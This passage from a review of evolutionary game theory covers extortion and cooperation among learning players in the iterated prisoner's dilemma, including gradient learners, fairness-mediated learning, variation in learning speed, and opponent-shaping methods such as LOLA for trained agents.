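Even above the golden ratio, a learner that takes small steps may not reach the best outcome. If b = 3, c = 1 and the fixed player uses y = 2/3 and z = 1/4, the learner earns 2 by always returning cooperation and only 9/7 by always defecting. But if the learner never forgives defection and starts with p below 1/5, each small increase in p lowers its payoff, so it moves towards ALLD. The fixed player can remove this trap by using a z no higher than 1/6. Reactive extortioners always avoid the trap because their p is above c/b, which is 1/3 here.

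These results assume that the unbending player knows how to respond, but Chen and Fu acknowledge that people may struggle to recognise extortion in time. The extortioner's individual moves look like ordinary reciprocity, and the unfairness appears only in the average payoffs over many rounds.

### When extortion loses outright

An extortioner can earn less than its co-player if T + S is below 2P, but not otherwise. In that case, two players who take turns exploiting each other earn less on average than two who always defect, so both can end up below P. The extortioner still imposes π₁ − P = χ(π₂ − P), but when both players earn less than P, it falls short by χ times as much as its co-player.

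Chen and Fu illustrate this with R = 1, S = −3, T = 2 and P = 0, where a player loses more by being exploited than it gains by exploiting. An extortioner with χ = 2 that reacts to payoffs as strongly as χ allows falls into the same cycle with a WSLS player as in the donation game, except that it always cooperates in the round after it exploits the WSLS player. The WSLS player defects in that round, so the extortioner loses 3. After each such loss, the extortioner cooperates again with probability 1/8; otherwise both defect and the cycle restarts.

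In each cycle, the extortioner exploits the WSLS player once and is exploited 8/7 times on average. The extortioner loses 0.45 per round, and the WSLS player loses 0.23. At χ = 5 they lose 0.58 and 0.12, so a greedier extortioner loses more and its opponent loses less. Both would do better if they always defected, which would give each of them 0.

This reversal cannot happen in the donation game or with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which most of the experiments use. It matters in conflicts where the victim loses much more than the exploiter gains. In those conflicts, an extortioner's advantage depends on the payoffs as well as the opponent.

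### When neither side is completely fixed

People who resist extortion don't always hold out, especially when their opponent has a bonus to win or power over them. Chen and Fu therefore let both players adapt and use a parameter ω to set their relative speeds. The first player uses a reactive strategy (p, q), and the second starts from a class A strategy with the probabilities y and z defined above:

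dp/dt = (1 − ω) ∂π₁/∂p, and likewise for q

dy/dt = ω ∂π₂/∂y, and likewise for z

Each player follows its own payoff gradient, and ω sets how fast the second player learns relative to the first. As ω approaches 0, only the first player adapts, as in the steering results. As ω approaches 1, only the second adapts, which is Press and Dyson's case if the first player is an extortioner. At intermediate values both players change, and the second learns faster when ω is above 1/2.

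A player who adapts quickly gains immediately but can lose influence over where the pair ends up, because each adjustment is a response to the slower player's strategy. This resembles the Red King effect between species. Chen and Fu find that an unbending player can still bring about fair cooperation when it learns quickly, as long as it stays somewhat unbending.

That proviso matters because y can rise to 1 in the model. Only y and z change, so the second player always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after exploiting the co-player. If y reaches 1, the second player also never defects after its own cooperation, so once it starts cooperating, an extortioner can exploit it indefinitely. Against an extortioner, the second player's payoff gradient pushes y towards 1, while the extortioner's gradient pushes p towards 1 as long as y and z stay in the unbending range. The result depends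 on which player concedes first. If p reaches 1 while the second player is still unbending, both cooperate fully and split the gains equally. If y reaches 1 first, the extortioner no longer has a reason to return cooperation.

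## Can exploitation last when both players learn?

An extortioner that also adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff tends to lose the gains from extortion. When both players learn, whether an unequal split can last depends on the payoffs, what each player can remember and how each player learns.

### Two gradient learners in the donation game

Suppose two players with reactive strategies both take small, repeated steps in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest. Each treats the other's current strategy as fixed. Wolfe and Plotkin calculate this direction. In terms of the long-run cooperation rates x₁ and x₂, player 1's two probabilities affect its payoff as follows:

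∂π₁/∂p₁ = (br₂ − c)x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)

∂π₁/∂q₁ = (br₂ − c)(1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

Player 2's formulas are the same with the labels exchanged. Player 1 raises both p₁ and q₁ if r₂ is above c/b and lowers both if r₂ is below it. The two probabilities change at different speeds because player 1 uses p₁ only after player 2 has cooperated, which happens in a share x₂ of rounds, and uses q₁ after player 2 has defected.

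| | r₂ above c/b | r₂ below c/b |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ above c/b | Both raise p and q | Player 1 lowers p and q, player 2 raises them |
| r₁ below c/b | Player 1 raises p and q, player 2 lowers them | Both lower p and q |

With b = 3 and c = 1, two players who start at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) are both above the threshold and move to full cooperation. Players who start with little cooperation may not reach full cooperation, because q then rises faster than p and reciprocity falls. Two identical learners follow the same arcs around TFT as a population under small mutations, and they too can stop among the equalizers.

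If both players have r below c/b, both become less cooperative. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that two identical learners who start below this threshold stay below it, provided their steps are small enough. Starting from GTFT does not prevent this decline. Two GTFT players have r = c/b exactly, so neither has a reason to change strategy, but if both become slightly more forgiving, they never return to GTFT.

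When the players are on opposite sides of the threshold, the more reciprocal one starts to exploit the other. Suppose player 1 begins as an extortioner with χ = 2, at (5/7, 0), and player 2 begins by always cooperating. Since r₂ is 0, player 1 lowers p₁. By the time p₁ reaches 1/3, player 1's payoff has risen from 2.29 to 2.67 and player 2's has fallen from 1.14 to 0. Until then, player 2 keeps cooperating because it pays better than defecting.

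Once p₁ drops below 1/3, player 2 gains by cooperating less. Player 1 now defects in most rounds, so q₂ falls much faster than p₂. When player 1 reaches ALLD, player 2 is at about (0.98, 0.76). Because player 1 then never cooperates, p₂ stays constant while q₂ keeps falling. Once q₂ is below about 0.65, r₂ exceeds 1/3 and player 1 gains by cooperating again. The players have now swapped positions, since player 2 is the more reciprocal one and profits from withholding cooperation.

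An unequal pair can stop changing only if both players are equalizers. Near such a point, let u and v be the amounts by which r₁ and r₂ exceed c/b. Subtracting the two gradient formulas shows that u changes in proportion to (2x₂ − 1)v, and v in proportion to (2x₁ − 1)u. If both players cooperate in more than half of rounds, or both in less than half, some small deviations grow. If only one of them cooperates in more than half, u and v circle around zero without shrinking, and finite learning steps widen the circles. So no unequal split in the donation game attracts nearby learners.

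### Lasting exploitation between identical learners

Other payoffs can make an unequal split last. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied two reactive players with the same payoffs and the same learning rule, who differ only in their starting strategies. Each player compares the consequences of one act of cooperation with those of one act of defection, including all later effects on both players' moves. If U is the payoff advantage of cooperating, player 1 changes p₁ at the rate

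dp₁/dt = p₁(1 − p₁) x₂ U

and changes q₁ by the same rule with q₁ in place of p₁ and 1 − x₂ in place of x₂. This is gradient learning with an extra factor, p₁(1 − p₁), which slows learning when a probability is close to 0 or 1, because the player then rarely tries the less common move. The model assumes that players change strategy much more slowly than they play rounds, so they can judge their payoffs accurately.

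Fujimoto and Kaneko found that pairs of learners end in full cooperation or full defection unless T + S exceeds R + P. When it does, as with the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, they can also settle into unequal states. In the donation game T + S equals R + P, so exploitation does not last. A reactive strategy can be exactly extortionate only when these sums are equal, so reactive learners cannot settle into lasting exploitation in any game where reactive extortion is possible.

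With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the most unequal stable state is the following.

| | Exploiter | Exploited player |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy (p, q) | (3/8, 0) | (1, 5/9) |
| Rounds in which the player cooperates | 25% | 67% |
| Payoff | 3.25 | 1.17 |

The exploiter earns more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, and the exploited player earns more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. An exploited player that cooperates at rate x₂ earns 1 + x₂/2 − 3x₂²/8, which is highest at x₂ = 2/3. An exploiter that cooperates at rate x₁ earns (29 + 2x₁ − 4x₁²)/9, which is highest at x₁ = 1/4. Both curves bend downwards because T + S exceeds R + P, so each player does best by cooperating some of the time. In the donation game the corresponding curves are straight lines, so a learner ends up always or never cooperating unless the line is flat.

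Fujimoto and Kaneko explain the condition by rewriting it as T − R > P − S, which means that a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. The exploiter's partner usually cooperates, so the exploiter is strongly tempted to defect. The exploited player's partner usually defects, so the exploited player loses less by cooperating.

The state a pair reaches depends heavily on where it starts. In one set of runs, with R raised to 3.25, player 1 always started at (0.9, 0.1) and player 2 at (0.9, q).

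| Player 2's starting q | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both move directly to full cooperation |
| 0.25 | Player 1 exploits player 2 permanently |
| 0.65 | Player 1 exploits player 2 at first, player 2 retaliates more, and both end in full cooperation |
| 0.70 | Player 1 exploits player 2 at first, but player 2 retaliates so strongly that it ends up exploiting player 1 |

Near the starting points that lead to mutual defection, a tiny change in the starting point can reverse which player exploits the other. A higher reward for mutual cooperation (R) makes exploitation less common. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, almost no starting points lead to cooperation at R = 2.5, and exploitation is no longer stable once R exceeds 4.

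"Stable" here means that after a small disturbance, a pair of learners who make small changes settles into the same unequal state or a neighbouring one, since these states form a continuous surface. This is much weaker than evolutionary stability. A (1, 5/9) mutant can invade a single population of players using (3/8, 0), because it earns 1.17 while they earn 1.

The unequal state is also not stable against every larger change of strategy. Suppose the exploiter alternates between cooperation and defection. The exploited player always cooperates after cooperation and forgives 5/9 of defections, so the exploiter earns 5/3 when it cooperates and 5 when it defects. Its average is 3.33, up from 3.25. The exploiter would switch if it were not restricted to reactive strategies, which cannot depend on the exploiter's own last move.

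Unlike extortion by long-lived hosts, this exploitation doesn't require the players to learn at different speeds. Fujimoto and Kaneko found the same set of stable unequal states when one player learned up to 30 times as fast as the other.

### When one learner remembers more

When both players learn, a reactive player can exploit a memory-one player, even though the memory-one player also remembers its own last move and can use every reactive strategy and many others. In *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021) found this exploitation in some of 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, and the memory-one player never exploited the reactive one. Against a fixed opponent using (0.9, 0.1), however, memory-one learners ended with a higher payoff than reactive learners, though they learned more slowly.

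Remembering its own moves led the exploiter to switch to alternation, which gained it 0.08 per round but raised its partner's payoff from 1.17 to 1.94. In the runs where both players learned, the memory-one player became generous after its own defections. It always cooperated in the next round if its partner had cooperated, and sometimes did so even if its partner had also defected. The reactive partner learned to take advantage of this.

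These pairs never settle on fixed strategies. When the memory-one player forgives more, its partner defects more. Forgiving then becomes less worthwhile, so the memory-one player forgives less and its partner cooperates more again. Fujimoto and Kaneko show that this cycle follows the kind of equations ecologists use for predators and prey. At its centre, the exploiter earns 2.5 and the exploited player earns 1, the same as it would earn from mutual defection. The cycles stay the same size, so the starting strategies determine which one a pair follows.

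Two memory-one learners can also end up in such a cycle, with either one as the exploiter. Exploitation lasted in these pairings only when T + S exceeded R + P. Fujimoto and Kaneko then compared all 15 ways a player can use information about the last round, and found only one pairing in which the player with the more complex strategy exploited the player with the simpler one.

### How selfish pairs usually end

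McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs of selfish learners in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Players used memory-one strategies with random starting probabilities. At each step, a player considered changing one probability by at most 0.1 and made the change only if that raised the player's own payoff. A run ended when neither player had changed anything for 10,000 steps.

About 6% of the pairs reached mutual cooperation, and nearly all the others ended in mutual defection. When both players started with ALLD, they never left that strategy. The two players' payoffs were about equal in more than 99% of runs. Selfish learning in the donation game therefore usually harms both players and almost never leaves one permanently ahead.

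In a second prisoner's dilemma, with T = 9, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, more than 99% of pairs again ended with equal payoffs, although T + S exceeds R + P. Taking turns pays more than mutual cooperation in this game, and Fujimoto and Kaneko's model excludes such games, so this does not directly test their result.

*Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) offers a closer comparison. It used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and let fixed pairs of memory-one players follow their payoff gradients. The average payoff ended only slightly above 1, and the few pairs that did better mostly reached full cooperation. (Learners who kept changing partners within a large population did much better.) Fujimoto and Kaneko's most unequal pair averages 2.2, so pairs like it must have been rare. The models differ in the strategies available, the choice of starting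 points and the learning rule, and it isn't clear which difference matters. For now, the evidence that exploitation can last between two selfish learners comes from one family of models.

Exploitation is common in games where the exploited player has no better option. In the snowdrift game, S is higher than P, so a player facing a constant defector does best to cooperate. McAvoy and colleagues found that only 27% of selfish pairs reached equal payoffs in one version of the game and 22% in another. In most other runs, one player always cooperated and the other always defected. Bergstrom and Lachmann's game of two species has the same payoff ranking, so its unequal outcomes persist even when both species evolve at the same speed.

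Reinforcement learning programs usually estimate the value of their moves from their rewards, without calculating a gradient. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that such programs can sustain only mutual defection if they remember nothing of earlier rounds, while one bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation. The cooperation rate in an experiment therefore depends on the programs' memory and how much they value future rewards, as well as on the learning algorithm. The paper also argues that, given the Folk theorem, a report that two programs have converged to an equilibrium is almost uninformative. Such a report also doesn't settle whether the players can be exploited.

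Much of the recent work concerns Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of the long-run value of each move in each situation. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) reviews studies in which the situation is the previous round's outcome. Researchers have mapped how the result depends on the starting point for one version of these learners, and have found that random fluctuations in learning can promote cooperation. But when Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to the steps of two reactive gradient learners, the pair still ended in mutual defection.

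Average cooperation rates can also hide exploitation. In Fujimoto and Kaneko's most unequal pair, one player cooperates in 25% of rounds and the other in 67%, which gives the same average as two players who each cooperate in 46% of rounds. Distinguishing these cases requires separate payoffs for each player.

### A learner that weighs fairness against efficiency

McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. A player with this rule sometimes accepts a change of strategy if it raises the two players' total payoff, and at other times accepts one only if it narrows the gap between their payoffs. If the current gap is d, the player pursues the higher total with probability

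e^(−d²/2σ²)

and otherwise pursues the smaller gap. The number σ sets how much inequality the player tolerates. In the donation game McAvoy and colleagues used σ = 0.1, so the player always pursues the higher total when the payoffs are equal, does so 61% of the time at a gap of 0.1, and hardly ever does so at a gap of 0.3.

One such learner is enough to lead a selfish partner out of mutual defection. When both players defect, their payoffs are equal but low, so the fair learner starts to cooperate occasionally, which lowers its own payoff and raises its partner's. It narrows this gap by cooperating less after its partner defects, and so becomes more reciprocal. Once it rewards cooperation strongly enough, the selfish partner gains by cooperating too, and both move towards full cooperation. In the donation game, more than 99% of pairs with one fair and one selfish learner reached an outcome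 that was both efficient and equal, compared with 6% of pairs with two selfish learners.

A player needs both aims, raising the total payoff and narrowing the gap between the two players. When McAvoy and colleagues had a player pursue only a higher total, it tended to cooperate unconditionally and its selfish partner exploited it. A player that cared only about the gap got equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness worked about as badly as pairing two selfish learners.

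Fair learners also resist a fixed extortioner. In simulations against the χ = 3 extortioner from the 2014 experiment with students, selfish learners learned to cooperate fully, but fair learners did not. The students behaved more like the fair learners, since their cooperation rose against the χ = 3 generous program but hardly changed against the extortioner.

### When learning rules themselves evolve

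If players can also change how they learn, selfish learning has to compete with other learning rules. McAvoy and colleagues modelled a large population of selfish and fair learners who meet in random pairs. Each pair takes a set number of learning steps, and the players' average payoffs then determine which learning rule spreads. More steps mean that strategies change faster relative to learning rules. The results for b = 2 and c = 1 were as follows.

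| Learning steps before payoffs count | Which rule spreads |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning, from any starting mixture |
| Between about 20 and 60 | Mostly whichever rule is already common enough |
| More than about 60 | Fair learning, from any starting mixture |

When learning rules change almost as quickly as strategies, a fair learner loses payoff by cooperating early, before its partner has had time to respond. With more learning steps, the gain from the partner's response exceeds this loss. After they finish learning, two selfish learners average about 0.06 each, because only 6% of such pairs reach the cooperative payoff of 1. A rare fair learner among them earns close to 1. In the simulations, fair learners replaced the selfish learners after starting as one in a thousand learners.

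The selfish learner never earns less than the fair learner it is paired with, but its rule can still die out. Selection depends on how a player's payoff compares with the population average, and selfish learners do badly against each other. Extortioners fail in a large population for a similar reason.

Selfish learning remains competitive in games where two selfish learners already reach efficient outcomes. In one version of the snowdrift game, they usually achieve the highest total payoff but divide it unequally. Replicator equations depend only on each rule's average payoff, so the unequal split doesn't put selfish learning at a disadvantage if each player gets the larger share equally often. Selection then barely favours either rule, and exploitation within pairs can continue.

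For these simulations, McAvoy and colleagues chose σ separately for each game, mostly by finding the value that gave the fair learner the highest payoff against a selfish one, although a single value of 0.25 gave similar results. They let only two learning rules compete and left out players who never change their strategy. A fixed extortioner with χ = 2 would earn 1.2 from a selfish learner who had learned to cooperate fully, more than the 1 from mutual cooperation, but 0 from another extortioner.

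## Does it help if learners in one population learn at different speeds?

Two selfish gradient learners who play only each other in the donation game usually end in mutual defection. In a large population where everyone plays everyone, the result can depend on how much their learning speeds differ. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners with reactive strategies. When all of them learned at the same speed, the population ended at ALLD. When some learned much faster than others, the population approached GTFT and earned almost as much as it would have under full cooperation.

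### The model

Each learner starts with a random reactive strategy. At every step, it plays the repeated donation game with the whole population, including itself. All learners then update their strategies at the same time, each by the gradient of its average payoff times its fixed learning rate, η.

In the equal-speed population, every η is 0.2. In the mixed-speed population, η varies evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average. The fastest learner therefore moves 39 times as far as the slowest for the same gradient. The benefit b is 1 and the cost c is 1/2, so the threshold c/b is 1/2 and GTFT is (1, 1/2). Both p and q stay between 0.001 and 0.999, so errors are rare.

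A learner's gradient is the average of its gradients against each co-player. Co-players whose degree of reciprocity r is above c/b push its p and q up, and the others push them down. At the start, r is above 1/2 on only one-eighth of the square, so most co-players push learners towards defection.

### Why slow learners keep their reciprocity

Against the starting population, every learner gains by lowering both p and q, whatever their current values. The incentive is weakest at TFT, where a learner still lowers p by 0.158 times its learning rate in the first step.

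The direction in which learners move changes as defection spreads. A player who faces constant defectors uses q in nearly every round and p almost never, so its payoff depends heavily on q and very little on p. In a population made up entirely of ALLD players, q falls 999 times as fast as p. A learner whose p and q start to fall only then loses all its forgiveness, while its p falls by little more than 0.001.

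| Learning rate | Fall in p in the first step, starting at TFT | Steps to lose a q of 0.8 among ALLD players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 160 |
| 0.2 | 0.032 | 8 |
| 0.39 | 0.061 | 5 |

Fast learners adapt while the population is still mixed, and their p and q fall together. Slow learners have barely changed by the time most others are defecting, so those who started with a high p keep it. Wolfe and Plotkin call this stage the collapse of forgiveness, and by its end every learner has the minimum q of 0.001. The mixed-speed population then has more ALLD players and a lower average p than the equal-speed one, but its most reciprocal members have a higher p than anyone in the equal-speed population.

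Slow learners lose payoff while this happens. Someone who still forgives 80% of defections in a population of defectors loses 0.4 per round, while a fast learner soon stops losing anything. Because learning rates are fixed in the model, these losses cannot drive slow learners out.

### The unforgiving line

The learners now lie along the bottom edge of the square, which Wolfe and Plotkin call the unforgiving line. Two players on this line hardly ever cooperate unless both are close to TFT, so p changes very slowly. Whether p rises or falls depends on the learner's own p and on its co-players.

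Suppose some co-players use (0.9, 0) and the rest always defect. The table, calculated from the gradient formulas with errors ignored, shows how large the first group must be before a learner gains by raising p or q.

| Learner's own p | Share needed for p to rise | Share needed for q to rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ALLD) | 40% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 2.3% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.8% | 12% |

Reciprocal learners need far fewer reciprocal partners. When two of them meet, one accidental act of cooperation sets off a long exchange of favours, so a slightly higher p raises their payoff a lot. The risk is small because a defector gives them few chances to return cooperation. Forgiveness loses more, because it means giving up c in nearly every round against a defector, so p starts to rise well before q does.

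A few players with a high p can therefore raise it further while everyone else's is still falling. As they approach TFT, they give the others more reason to cooperate, and eventually even the ALLD players gain by raising p. When everyone learns at the same speed, too few players reach the line with a high enough p to start this process.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested whether learning speeds still matter once a population reaches the line. When they gave all members of a mixed-speed population the same low learning rate at that point, it still went to GTFT. When they instead gave members of an equal-speed population varied rates, it still went to ALLD. Learning speed affects the outcome by changing which values of p remain when forgiveness has gone.

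### When the line leads to ALLD and when to TFT

Wolfe and Plotkin's first theorem gives sufficient conditions for each outcome, whatever the learning rates. For each learner, let s be its degree of reciprocity, which is p − 0.001 on the line. A learner at ALLD gains by raising p exactly when the population average of

(bs − c)(1 + s)

is above 0. If it is, every other learner gains by raising p too, because more reciprocal learners give more weight to reciprocal co-players. Everyone's p rises, which raises the average again, and the whole population reaches TFT in a finite number of steps, provided that q stays at its minimum.

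The condition for ALLD uses the same average, except that each positive term is first divided by (1 − 0.998s)². This gives every reciprocal co-player the greatest weight it could have for any learner. If the average is still below 0, no learner gains by raising p, so everyone's p falls. This lowers the average further, and the population reaches ALLD.

For example, a population whose p values are spread evenly along the whole line meets the condition for TFT, with an average of about 1/12. Wolfe and Plotkin's example for ALLD has 35% of players at ALLD and the rest spread evenly up to a p of about 0.72. Many populations meet neither condition, and the theorem doesn't determine where they go.

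The half of the theorem about ALLD applies to the full model, but the cooperative half is proved only for a simplified model in which q cannot rise. A learner who gains by lowering p on the line also gains by lowering q, so a population heading for ALLD stays on the line. A population heading for TFT leaves it, because once everyone's r is above c/b, everyone gains by forgiving more, which raises q.

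The theorem also doesn't determine what happens to either simulated population when it first reaches the line. The equal-speed population meets the condition for ALLD by step 1,900, after which its decline is certain. The mixed-speed population leaves the line before it meets the condition for TFT, so the evidence that it reaches cooperation comes from simulation.

### Passing through extortion

Many of the learners on the unforgiving line are extortioners, although Wolfe and Plotkin do not describe them that way. Under the formula from Hilbe and colleagues, a strategy with q = 0 is extortionate whenever p is between c/b and 1. With c/b = 1/2, a player at p = 0.8 is an extortioner with χ = 2, and one at p = 0.64 has χ = 5. This correspondence is approximate because the minimum q is 0.001, and it fails close to TFT, where rare errors already produce a lot of cooperation.

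Wolfe and Plotkin list extortionate strategies among those that a larger, memory-one strategy space would add. That space would add many more extortionate strategies, but the square of strategies they study already includes the reactive ones.

The table above shows why the population passes through these strategies without settling on any of them. If 10% of co-players use (0.9, 0) and the rest defect, a learner with a p of 0.5 lowers it, while a learner with a p of 0.9 raises it. For any mixture on the line, if a learner's gradient in p is zero, a slightly higher p makes it positive and a slightly lower p makes it negative, so learners move away from the balance point in either direction. Some extortioners become more demanding until they simply defect, and others become fairer until they start to forgive.

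As they do under imitation, extortioners help the population leave defection. They extort almost nothing on the way, because their co-players hardly cooperate. If two players both use (0.8, 0.001), each earns about 0.0025 per round.

### From the line to GTFT

Learners near TFT leave the line first. At step 4,500 of the mixed-speed simulation, all learners are still on the line, some of them clustered near TFT. By step 4,600 that cluster has begun to climb the right-hand edge of the square, while faster learners cut across the interior. Slower learners follow in wider arcs and end up more forgiving. By step 5,800 all learners have reached the maximum p of 0.999, and their q values average 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

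Without mistakes, the population could stay anywhere along this edge where r is at least c/b, because a player who never sees a defection never uses q. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) prove more generally, in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, that in a population of identical memory-one players who always cooperate after mutual cooperation, small changes in the other three probabilities do not affect payoffs.

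Errors remove this freedom. If co-players reciprocate strongly enough, a player gains by forgiving a little more, because that ends accidental feuds sooner. If they forgive too much, the player gains by forgiving less. Wolfe and Plotkin's second theorem shows that GTFT is the only resting point for q on the edge. Unless every player on the edge uses q = 1 − c/b − 0.001, which is 0.499, at least one of them can gain by changing q.

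The proof covers mixtures as well as uniform populations. Suppose two players with different values of q face the same population. The less forgiving one gives more weight to highly reciprocal co-players, who reward forgiveness. If the more forgiving player cannot gain by changing q, the less forgiving one still gains by raising it, so both can be at rest only if every co-player is exactly neutral.

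At GTFT, changing p brings no gain either, because GTFT is an equalizer. LaPorte and colleagues prove that, among memory-one strategies, the points where a uniform population stops changing are exactly the equalizers.

In these units, each player in a GTFT population earns 0.499 per round, compared with 0.4995 in an ALLC population and 0.0005 in an ALLD population. Slow learners therefore make cooperation possible without gaining a larger share of the benefits, unlike the slow hosts who extort fast-evolving symbionts.

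The last part of the approach is extremely slow. As the average q nears 1/2, some of the most forgiving players gain by reciprocating cooperation less often. Most of the others then forgive less, which makes exploitation less profitable, and nearly all the exploiters return to the edge. At step 25,000 one learner was still away from the edge, at about (0.68, 0.999).

To see what would happen next, Wolfe and Plotkin sampled 125 learners, including the stray one, and weighted them to represent the full population. They multiplied all the learning rates by 100 and ran ten billion more steps. The stray learner ended at about (0.999, 0.502), and the others were very close to GTFT. This suggests that the population converges to GTFT, although it had not fully reached it by the end of the run.

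### How stable is GTFT?

Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) is a fixed point because a population exactly at GTFT stays there, but it is not locally stable because a small disturbance can grow.

The outcome depends on the learning rates. If learners with equal speeds all become slightly more forgiving, they keep the same strategy as one another as they decline and never return to GTFT, like the identical pairs in the previous section. Wolfe and Plotkin's proof requires ηb to be at most (1 − c/b)². Their simulations meet this condition, with a rate of 0.2 and a limit of 0.25.

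In a mixed-speed population, the learners' strategies diverge at the first step. As at the start, slow learners keep a high p while the others become less cooperative, and the slow learners' reciprocity later draws the others back toward cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin raised the q of 250 GTFT players by one millionth. The equal-speed population moved to the unforgiving line, from which it is certain to reach ALLD. The mixed-speed population also moved away from GTFT at first but then recovered.

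They repeated the test with less uniform disturbances, running it 500 times for each kind of population. In each run, they moved between 1% and 100% of the 250 players, each by up to 0.01 in its own random direction.

| Learning rates | Runs in which players returned to the maximum p |
|---|---|
| All 0.2 | None, and no single player returned |
| Between 0.01 and 0.39 | All 500, and every player returned |

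The equal-speed proof covers only players who all move to the same strategy, so the evidence for these scattered disturbances is the simulations.

This recovery is a much weaker property than evolutionary stability. GTFT is not even neutrally stable, because ALLD mutants can invade. These tests include no such mutants, and the displaced players start very close to GTFT and keep learning. The mixed-speed result shows that a population of learners can recover from small deviations, but not how it would respond if defectors kept arriving.

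### How much variation is needed

Cooperation in the mixed-speed population depends on the payoffs as well as the learners. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 25 populations for each of many combinations of b/c and variation in speed, with 10, 100 or 1,000 learners. In the least varied populations, every learner had η = 0.2. In the most varied, half had η = 0.01 and half had η = 0.39.

Raising b/c made cooperation more common, partly because more of the starting strategies then reward it. The share that do, those with r above c/b, is (1 − c/b)²/2, which is 2% at b/c = 1.25, 12.5% at 2 and 28% at 4. Greater variation in learning speed lowered the b/c at which populations began to cooperate. At some low values of b/c, no amount of variation was enough, so differences in speed determine whether a population cooperates only in a middle range of b/c.

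Outcomes were unpredictable in small populations. With ten learners, only some of the runs reached cooperation for much of the range, while with 1,000, nearly all the runs for a given combination ended the same way. The model sets learning rates independently of starting strategies, so cooperation depends on some learners happening to be both slow and reciprocal. If rates are spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, about one learner in a hundred has a rate below 0.05 and a starting p above 0.9, so a population of 1,000 has about ten such learners and a population of ten usually has none.

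This also means that variation in speed only preserves reciprocity that already exists. If everyone starts near ALLD, slow learners have nothing to keep.

### Other ways to keep reciprocity

Random changes in strategy can have the same effect as variation in learning speed. Wolfe and Plotkin gave every learner the same rate and added a small random change to p and q at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in one simulation and 0.05 in another. Both populations settled around GTFT, with more spread when the noise was greater. This probably happens because the pull on p along the unforgiving line is so weak that chance can carry some learners up to a high p. Noise does not rescue isolated pairs. By step 1,240, 98.9% of 1,000 such pairs were cooperating in less than 5% of rounds.

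Noise can help a pair cooperate if the learners remember more than reactive learners do. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two programs that learn much as Q-learners do and remember the previous round. When the programs updated their estimates without random error, at most 40–50% of starting points led to lasting cooperation. When they learned from limited samples of play, the figure rose above 80%. They cooperated by learning WSLS, which reactive learners cannot use because it also depends on a player's own last move.

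Cooperation can also emerge among equally fast learners who meet one partner at a time. McAvoy and colleagues let 1,000 memory-one learners with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 change partners at random after every step. Their average payoff first fell and then rose to 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. In an infinite-population version with reactive strategies, payoffs fell as most players moved towards ALLD, then recovered because some players had stayed near TFT and later made it worthwhile for the others to cooperate.

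Meeting partners separately probably helps at the edges of the square. A learner whose q is 0 cannot lower it after meeting a defector, but can raise it after meeting a reciprocal partner. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners average over all their co-players before they update, so the average includes the defectors' full downward pull on q. But the two models also differ in payoffs, starting strategies and learning rates (0.001 against an average of 0.2), and it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

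Which players learn slowly can matter as much as how slowly they learn. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, simulated networks of about 100 players who either cooperate or defect unconditionally and copy successful neighbours. When players with many neighbours updated less often, cooperation spread at a lower benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) than when everyone updated equally often, because well-connected cooperators kept their strategy long enough for their neighbours to copy it. When well-connected players updated more often than the rest, the b/c needed for cooperation rose.

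## Do trained AI agents learn to extort, and does it last?

Trained agents learn to extort opponents that keep adjusting their strategies to raise their own payoffs. When two agents that can extort train against each other, they usually end up cooperating, though not under every training method.

Researchers call the skill involved opponent shaping. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines it as acting to manipulate how a co-player learns, and therefore how it later behaves. An agent that does this is called a shaper. The selfish gradient learners described earlier are called naive learners because they treat the co-player as a fixed part of the environment.

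### Anticipating the opponent's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method designed to shape other learners, known as LOLA. A naive learner changes its strategy θ₁ to raise its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂) against the opponent's present strategy θ₂. A LOLA learner raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead, where Δθ₂ is the gradient step that a naive opponent is about to take. This adds a term to the learner's update, proportional to

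(∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first factor in the extra term is how much the learner gains when the opponent's strategy changes, and the second is how the learner's own strategy alters the direction of the opponent's next step. In the donation game, a naive co-player moves towards cooperation if the learner's degree of reciprocity r is above c/b. The extra term therefore gives the learner a reason to reciprocate that a naive learner lacks.

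Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Adding 2 to each gives the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, where mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each player 0, and a fixed extortioner's payoff approaches 1.5 as its extortion factor χ grows. Two naive learners with memory-one strategies averaged 0.02 each over 50 runs. Two LOLA learners averaged 0.94 each, mostly by learning tit-for-tat.

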